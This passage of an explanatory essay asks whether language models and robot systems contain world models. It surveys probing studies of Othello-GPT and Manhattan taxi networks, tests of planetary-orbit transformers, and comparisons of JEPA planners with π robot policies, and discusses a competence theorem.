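An ordinary test reports only the first column, where Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score. The second column shows that some of its correct answers came from caution. Even so, the gap between the two columns is large for most of the models, and it is slightly larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for people. The human figures slightly overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which most raters agreed. The strongest models notice most hidden requirements in everyday life, but they most often miss the type in the car-wash question, where an object has to be in a certain place.

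Training can also raise a score on a whole type of question. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73% on VSI-Bench for a system built on a 4-billion-parameter model, after training on large collections of spatial questions. That beats Gemini-3.8-Flash with its agent system and is close to the human average, but it isn't good evidence that the small model understands rooms almost as well as a person does. A stricter test would use tasks that no one could have practised. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts the player in an unfamiliar video game without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning. Success requires learning a new transition function during play, so publicised answers don't help.

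### What the theorem implies about failure

If a language model fails at the goals in some domain, the competence theorem's premise is false for that domain, so the theorem implies nothing about what the model contains there.

Read in reverse, the theorem helps the critics. Suppose a wet plastic cup slips out of a robot's grip half the time, but the robot's choices imply that it slips only a fifth of the time. The estimate is off by 0.3. Rearranging the theorem's bound gives the most that such an agent can achieve at goals of depth n:

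1 − δ ≤ 2P(1−P) / ((n−1) × error²)

With P = 0.5 and n = 101, the right-hand side is 0.5/(100 × 0.09), or about 0.056. So for some goal with at most 101 sub-goals, the robot's chance of success is at most about 6% of the best possible. With a smaller error of 0.1, the limit is 50%. An agent with a bad model of how cups behave can't be reliable at every long task involving cups, whatever its design.

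We can't tell from the theorem which task the robot will fail. That task might be to bet on how many of fifty cups will slip, which no householder would need it to do. A robot that always used both hands might clear the table every evening despite its false estimate. The reverse reading therefore rules out general competence without an accurate model, but not competence at a particular chore.

It also assumes that the world model is inaccurate, which a critic still has to establish by other means. LeCun is right that a robot that could do almost anything in a kitchen would need an accurate model of how the things there behave. Whether a network that predicts tokens could learn such a model is a separate question, and a wrong answer about a car wash does little to settle it.

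## What world models have been found inside language models?

It is hard to tell from a wrong answer whether a network lacks a world model or has one it doesn't use. Some researchers have therefore trained networks on small worlds whose rules they know completely, and looked inside the networks for those rules.

The best-known of these networks is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules, but the move the network rated most likely was almost always legal.

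To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probes read a board with one disc changed. The network's predicted moves changed to match the new board, with about 0.1 mistakes per position, compared with 2.7 without the alteration. So the network was using the board that the probes had found.

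These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, had done badly when trained to detect whether each disc was black or white. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on that distinction identified the state of the board almost perfectly.

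Othello-GPT's internal board represents the current state of the game. To keep it accurate, the network has to work out which discs each move flipped, so it must apply at least part of the game's transition function (the rules for how a move changes the board) to the moves it reads. The experiments don't show that it predicts the board that would follow from a move that hasn't been made. Its training doesn't require this, because choosing a legal move takes only the present board.

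Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama 2, a general language model, in 2023. When the model read the name of a place, a linear probe could estimate the latitude and longitude from its activations. Other probes could estimate when historical figures died, or when songs and films came out. In the largest version of the model, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. A static map like this is further from a predictive world model than Othello-GPT's board, because a network could place every city correctly without being able to predict anything that happens there.

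There is less evidence about newer commercial models, partly because outsiders can't inspect their activations. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains, compares this with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. The last step comes close to predicting the result of an action, though only for line length. A 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, cited in *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), found that language models can build representations from the prompt but sometimes fail to use them.

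### Two routes to the same corner

A network can make legal moves while representing very little of the game's state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

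They propose two stricter tests. First, if two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. For example, if a taxi can reach a corner by going north then east, or east then north, the same onward routes are open to it either way. Second, if two sequences lead to different states, the model should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them.

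Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on journeys through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. In the detour tests, the researchers replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones, but always left a route to the destination.

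| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same-state test | 10% | 50% |
| Different-states test (share of distinguishing continuations recognised) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
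| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest route on 97% of journeys that were not in its training data, but it could barely handle detours.

The same-state scores look worse than they are because the test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if it gave any turn in any of them a probability below 1% after the other route. If 98% of continuations met this threshold, with the failures spread evenly, the network would pass only 55% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a score of 10% corresponds to about 93% of continuations meeting the threshold. The detours are stronger evidence that something was wrong with the first network.

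Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's directions, using 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections. Their program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that set off in the wrong direction and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

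Some networks do well on these tests. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% or more on both. A version trained on tournament games scored zero on the same-state test, and when one move in ten was replaced, it completed only 5% of games legally. In both worlds, the network trained on random moves learned much more than the one trained only on good moves.

General language models did poorly in a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, who gave several of them puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

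### Orbits without Newton

A network might predict a world well without learning the laws behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that positions could serve as tokens. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

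Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by training it further on a small number of examples of a new task. A network that already represents positions, velocities and masses should quickly learn to predict anything that depends on them in a simple way. They first tried 100 artificial tasks of this kind, and the network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

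They then asked it for the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the force can't be worked out from the path alone. The researchers therefore supplied two true forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to infer. The predictions were still poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, but it didn't have to infer these from a list of coordinates.

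Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have stated the relevant law if asked, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the test partly measured whether they could recognise where the law applied.

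In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the failure came partly from the tokens. At the start of training, a network treats neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, and Vafa's network had only partly learned which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to tolerate its own errors.

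Their network then learned different things depending on how much of the path it received as input. When it received 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less well. When it received only the last two, which are enough to determine the next one under Newton's laws, its activations encoded the force almost exactly and the ellipse less well. The researchers named the first kind of network after Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and the second after Newton. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

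The reply partly supports both sides. Next-step prediction can lead a transformer to represent forces, but the researchers had to build in the knowledge that two positions are enough to predict the next one. Numbers also worked better than tokens here, which fits LeCun's long-standing complaint that tokens suit continuous signals badly.

The Keplerian network also shows how a predictive world model differs from a law of nature. It predicts the next state accurately, which is all a predictive world model has to do. Its weakness would appear if something disturbed the orbit, such as a spacecraft firing its engine halfway along its recorded path. An ellipse fitted to the whole path would then be wrong, but a network that computes the force from the last two positions could be right again once both positions came after the burn.

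### A map, a patchwork or just enough

People have read these results in three ways, each with a different prediction about unfamiliar conditions.

On the first reading, the network has a coherent model, so it should do about as well on unfamiliar routes as on familiar ones and quickly learn new tasks set in the same world. Othello-GPT's success with random detours fits this reading.

The second possibility is that the network has a patchwork of local rules. A rule in Othello might apply only when someone has just played a certain square and a particular neighbouring square is occupied. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found such "bags of heuristics" in networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic. A patchwork should fail when no rule fits or when two rules conflict, even if every part of the situation is familiar.

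A patchwork of local rules can still be a world model if the rules cover every case and agree with one another. A street map of Manhattan, for example, is a list of 9,846 local facts, and a navigator who knew them all would know the whole map. Even an incomplete patchwork may be enough for many purposes. Lu and colleagues point out that a long task often depends on a few bottleneck steps, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and that errors elsewhere may never matter.

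The third reading is that the network learns only the distinctions its training task requires. It should then fail at any new task that depends on other distinctions, even in a familiar position. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the networks' boards often contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Yet their results also show that such networks learn more than a list of legal moves. A transformer trained first to predict moves and then to say which colour had more discs was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without the first stage of training.

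A study by Beckmann and colleagues suggests a fourth possibility, that a network has a good map but loses track of its position on it. They examined the activations of Vafa's random-walk taxi network and found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another, the network usually chose the turn that was correct for the new intersection.

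They also tested whether the network represents where each street leads, and so whether it predicts the next state as well as recording the current one. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, supplied a direction, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. For 77% of streets, it was the correct next intersection, and for 93% the correct intersection was in the top five. This is some of the clearest evidence of a transition function inside a network trained only to predict the next token.

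Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible map implied by the network's directions to overlap between its activation patterns for different intersections. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activations. The random pairs of intersections in Vafa's tests were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. On long rides that were still far from their goal, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and another intersection's pattern could become stronger. The network then chose a turn that was legal at that other intersection. In the same-state test, Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the activations showed the right intersection for both routes in every pair. The 94 pairs that failed did so later, on the long continuations.

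If that explanation is right, strengthening the position signal should help. When the researchers did this after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a harsh detour test rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so losing track of position was probably not the network's only problem.

This defence covers only the network trained on random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues examined the one trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read only 13% of intersections, and a probe for where streets lead was right 24% of the time. The earlier 91% figure for a probe on this network counted positions during rides, so it gave busy intersections more weight. The network did have an internal pattern that represents the direction of the destination and influences its turns. That pattern and some knowledge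 of the usual streets may be enough to give good directions until something forces the taxi off its route.

More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network for six passes over the random walks instead of Vafa's one, because its performance was still improving after the first. It scored 65% on the same-state test and completed 85% of routes when three-quarters of its turns were replaced, compared with 50% and 74% for Vafa's network. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well raised the scores to 71% and 95%.

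Training data seems to have made the largest difference. General language models are trained on far more varied data than any network trained on taxi routes, but people seldom write about actions that no sensible person would take. A model may therefore be good at predicting what happens when people do things properly, but worse at predicting the results of unusual actions.

### What probes and behavioural tests miss

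A probe can detect only what a researcher thinks to look for, as the early linear probes for Othello showed. It can also create some of the structure it appears to find. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear readout of latitude and longitude to the taxi network's patterns, and it scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The same readout scored 0.53 on an untrained network. Rides through neighbouring intersections probably shared enough tokens for the readout to produce a rough map by itself.

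Editing the activations is a better test than probing alone, because it shows whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Richens and colleagues argue that this test can become circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to edits to its world model is close to assuming that it has a causal world model. The objection seems weaker against the Othello experiment, because the edit could have had no effect or produced nonsensical output.

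In principle, one could use the theorem's extraction procedure on a commercial model whose activations are secret. The procedure also recovers transition probabilities, whereas most probes recover only states. But if an agent plans badly, the procedure can miss what the agent knows, and Richens and colleagues accept that a probe might still find it.

A map reconstructed from a network's behaviour can differ greatly from the one in its activations. For the taxi network trained on random walks, Vafa's reconstruction, which also relied on behaviour alone, contained false streets, while the activations contained a nearly complete and accurate map. The false streets came from the network's trouble keeping track of position, not from bad planning.

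### Can a good driver have a bad map?

The network trained on shortest routes gave good directions, but its policy implied an impossible map. This doesn't contradict the competence theorem, because the network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

Most importantly, the network's range of goals is too narrow for the theorem to apply. The network accepts thousands of destinations, but "arrive there eventually" is always a goal of depth 1, and the theorem applies only from depth 2. Richens and colleagues note that at depth 1 their bound allows any error. To reach one destination at a time, the network needs only one workable route for each journey, so it can be wrong about every street those routes avoid.

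The model also fails the competence condition on the goals it does accept. If it always takes its most probable turn, a given journey either succeeds every time or fails every time, because the streets are fixed. One failed journey therefore puts the failure rate δ at 1, and about 1% of its test journeys failed. When the researchers chose the start and destination at random from the whole city and sampled the turns, a quarter of its routes were invalid.

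Two other mismatches are easier to repair. The network is given a list of turns, not the taxi's current intersection, but Cifuentes's version of the theorem allows hidden states. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which fails here because an illegal turn ends the ride. Leaving the taxi where it was after an illegal turn would fix this.

The theorem's standard covers only situations that an agent's own choices can lead to, so it excludes detours. But a taxi forced onto a side street has to do much the same as one told to visit the side street and then the destination. The network's collapse under detours therefore suggests that it would do badly at goals of depth 2 or more if it could accept them.

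Suppose someone trained a taxi network to accept the either-or goals used in the theorem's proof. To ask about one street, they could offer it two options:

- Go north first. Later, drive east from the corner of interest and arrive at a particular next corner.
- Go south first. Later, drive east from the same corner and arrive anywhere else.

Only one of these is possible, because the street leads to only one place. If the network had some chance of achieving every such goal, we could tell from its first turns where every street in Manhattan leads.

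## Do systems built around an explicit world model do better?

The taxi networks were trained to predict turns, and any street map they learned was a by-product. LeCun proposes training a system to predict the results of actions, then having it use those predictions to search for what to do. If language models fail at physical tasks because they lack such a predictive model, systems that have one should succeed at those tasks. Researchers have built several such systems and tested some on real robots.

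### How a JEPA learns and plans

A JEPA for control learns from recordings of what a camera saw and what the robot did. As in LeCun's 2022 design, an encoder turns each frame into a representation s[t], and a predictor estimates the next one from s[t] and the robot's action a[t]. Training lowers the sum of two terms:

‖Pred(s[t], a[t]) − s[t+1]‖² + λR

The first term is the prediction error. R penalises collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same representation, and λ sets the weight of R. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) computes R by projecting a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far the values along each direction differ from a standard bell curve. If the encoder collapsed, the values along any one direction would all be equal and R would be large.

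Other JEPAs avoid collapse by freezing a pretrained encoder and training only the predictor. V-JEPA, which learns from video without actions, hides parts of a clip and predicts their representations from the rest. To avoid collapse, it takes its targets from a second encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind this method is still limited.

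To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as well as the current view. It samples a few hundred random action sequences, runs each through the predictor, and measures how far the predicted final representation is from the goal's. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them, and repeats. LeWorldModel tests 300 sequences in each of up to 30 rounds and keeps the best 30 each time. The robot then carries out some or all of the best sequence, looks again, and plans again.

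### A robot arm guided by pictures

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video and froze it. They then trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Without further training, the system controlled arms of the same type in two laboratories absent from the recordings. It moved a cup to the right place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a 2024 robot policy that imitates recorded movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

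However, people did much of the planning. The researchers chose two intermediate stages and supplied a picture of each, one with the gripper holding the object and one with the object near its destination. The system moved from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule. It used its world model to choose arm movements towards the next picture, searching only one action ahead.

The system took 16 seconds to choose each action. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to test a tenth as many candidate actions, which is about 150 times as long per candidate. It never completed the pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's view that generating every visible detail is a wasteful way to plan, although Cosmos was also a much larger network.

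*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) removed the intermediate pictures and gave the robot only a picture of the finished result. The V-JEPA 2 planner then failed every time, because it chooses actions that bring the scene closer to the goal picture, and moving a cup starts with steps that take the scene further from it. The researchers added a second world model that predicts seconds ahead in a single step, and used its first predicted state as the target for the detailed model. Success rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box.

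LeCun proposed a stack of this kind in 2022, and these results are good evidence that it can work on a real robot. The coarse model was also more accurate than a chain of detailed predictions beyond about 1.5 seconds, as his answer to compounding errors requires. But the planner that always failed to move a cup across a table had the same detailed world model as the one that usually succeeded, so an explicit world model was not enough even for that task.

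### Surprise at impossible events

Babies tend to look longer at events that seem impossible, and psychologists use this to study what they expect. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted the method for neural networks. V-JEPA predicts the representation of the next frames, and its "surprise" is the distance between that prediction and the representation of the frames that appear. The researchers showed it pairs of videos that were the same except for one impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. V-JEPA passed if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

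It scored 98% on one set of simulated videos, 66% on another, and 62% on a set of real videos. Two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored barely better than untrained networks.

The language models took a different test from V-JEPA. Because they output only text, Garrido and colleagues asked them to compare two videos and say which was impossible, whereas V-JEPA needed only to make a larger internal error on the impossible one. Both language models also date from 2024, and Garrido and colleagues say their results do not mean that language models cannot learn intuitive physics.

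VideoMAEv2 is a better comparison because it predicts pixels and could be given the surprise test. It also scored close to chance. The study is therefore better evidence for predicting representations instead of pixels than for preferring JEPAs to language models, but even that evidence is limited because the two networks had different training data.

V-JEPA was near chance at detecting when objects passed through each other or failed to react to a collision. It also takes no actions as input, so it predicts what an observer will see next rather than what an agent's action would cause. It isn't yet a predictive world model by the definition used here.

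### Smaller models and taller stacks

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. It trains on one GPU in a few hours and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a JEPA that uses a large frozen image encoder. It did better than that JEPA at pushing a T-shaped block into position, but worse on the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Probes could read the agent's position from its representations as accurately as from those of another JEPA that planned better, so its weaker planning was probably due to its predictions or its search. Each LeWorldModel learns only one simulated environment, from 10,000 or 20,000 recorded episodes, and the goals are only about 25 time steps away.

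AMI Labs' main result so far is *H-JEPA* (2026), whose five authors, including LeCun, all list the company as their affiliation, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). Each level of its hierarchy has its own representation, and the higher levels discard fast-changing details they could not predict. In a simulated maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The researchers have also tested its plans against recordings of real robots but have not yet used it to control one.

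The newsletter also attributes a larger project from the same week to AMI, though the paper lists Meta and Canadian institutions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. Prediction error fell so regularly as computing power increased that a curve fitted to the smaller models closely forecast the errors of the largest ones.

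At first, more computing power did not reliably help the models reach around an obstacle in simulation. It did once the researchers trained them on chains of ten of their own predictions instead of two. This change reduced compounding errors, which had been a problem for this architecture.

### Robot policies that start as language models

Physical Intelligence's π models control robots without a separate world model or search. They start as vision-language models, which read images and text, and learn from robot recordings to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0-FAST outputs these movements as tokens.

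Two of the JEPA teams tested these policies and their own planners on the same type of arm. The table's first two rows come from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and the other three from Zholus and colleagues.

| Task | JEPA planner | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, cup | 70% | 68% | 52% |
| Pick and place, box | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Grasp | 67% | 5% | 22% |
| Lift | 50% | 0% | 12% |
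| Pick and place | 27% | 53% | 40% |

The two studies found different approaches better at pick-and-place. The 0% for lifting is misleading, because π0.5 must have lifted objects to succeed at pick-and-place in the same study. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in π0.5's robot training data. If so, π0.5 could lift objects but did not connect the movement with the instruction.

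The JEPA planners received a picture of the goal, while the π models received words. A picture gives the exact position of everything, but somebody has to produce it. A household robot, for example, would need a picture of the cleared table before it could clear the table. Zholus and colleagues made their goal pictures by moving the robot through a set motion and placing the object by hand.

The hierarchical study's effective sample is also smaller than its 50 trials per object, because these were five attempts at each of ten arrangements, and attempts at the same arrangement mostly had the same result. The difference between 70% and 68% is not meaningful, and even the gap for the box is uncertain. The JEPA researchers also ran all of these tests themselves.

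Physical Intelligence's own tests involved much longer tasks. In April 2025 it reported that a mobile robot running π0.5 had completed 10- to 15-minute cleaning tasks in the kitchens and bedrooms of homes that were not in its training data. In the JEPA studies, the arm stayed at a table and moved one object or opened or closed a drawer.

The JEPA planners used less robot data than the π models. The hierarchical planner learned from about 130 hours of it, around 77 times less than the π models used. The JEPAs also depend on much larger collections of video, and the π models on much larger collections of images and text from the web. More robot data did not guarantee better results. The RoboJEPA models had about 50 times as many hours as the hierarchical planner and did worse at pick-and-place, though in a different test.

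### Is the missing part the cause?

The best support for LeCun comes from simulated mazes, where the competing methods had the same body and received goals in the same way. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* trained systems on 25 maze layouts and tested them on 20 new ones. On the longest journeys, the hierarchical planner reached the goal 83% of the time, compared with 48% for the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that acted without searching a world model. A planner with a single-level world model reached the goal 44% of the time, so the advantage on these journeys came from adding the hierarchy.

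The robot results give less support to LeCun's diagnosis. The π models have no explicit world model, yet they learned to pick up and place objects after training on robot data. They should have failed if the lack of such a model were what stopped language models from handling objects. At least part of what an ordinary language model lacks is therefore experience of controlling a robot, and that lack is little evidence of a flaw in its architecture.

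Moving a cup also doesn't show that JEPAs could match the general abilities of language models. None of these world-model systems writes software or proves theorems. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to a language model. The combined model set records for its size on several tests, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between the two approaches.

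### Build the model in, or let it form?

The competence theorem applies equally to agents with a built-in world model and agents without one. We can't use it to determine whether π0.5 has formed a world model, because no robot discussed here comes close to the competence it requires.

Richens and colleagues argue for building the model explicitly because a general agent has to learn how its environment works anyway. LeCun adds that a planner can take on a new task without retraining, by searching for a different outcome. It can also apply what he calls guardrails, penalties that rule out any plan with a dangerous predicted result before the robot moves. This is an advantage over a policy that outputs only an action. But a guardrail can only rule out outcomes that the model represents. For example, a rule against breaking glasses won't stop a robot arm from hitting a glass at the edge of the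 table if the encoder has discarded that glass.

An explicit world model can still be hard to inspect. A JEPA's predictions are long lists of numbers, and Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate image generator to interpret them. That generator also adds some motion that the JEPA didn't predict. The theorem's extraction procedure could recover probabilities that are easier to read than a JEPA's predictions, even from an agent with no explicit model, if the agent is competent enough.

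The argument for letting a world model form during training builds on Zhu's point that one training objective can teach a network both to choose actions and to predict their results. The same objective can also teach the network to infer which action led to an observed change. The network can learn from silent video and robot recordings as well as text, and nobody has to decide in advance which details the world model should keep.

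The drawback is that the network may learn to predict a result without using that knowledge when it acts, as the car-wash answers showed. Developers can still add an explicit search later if the network's predictions are accurate enough.
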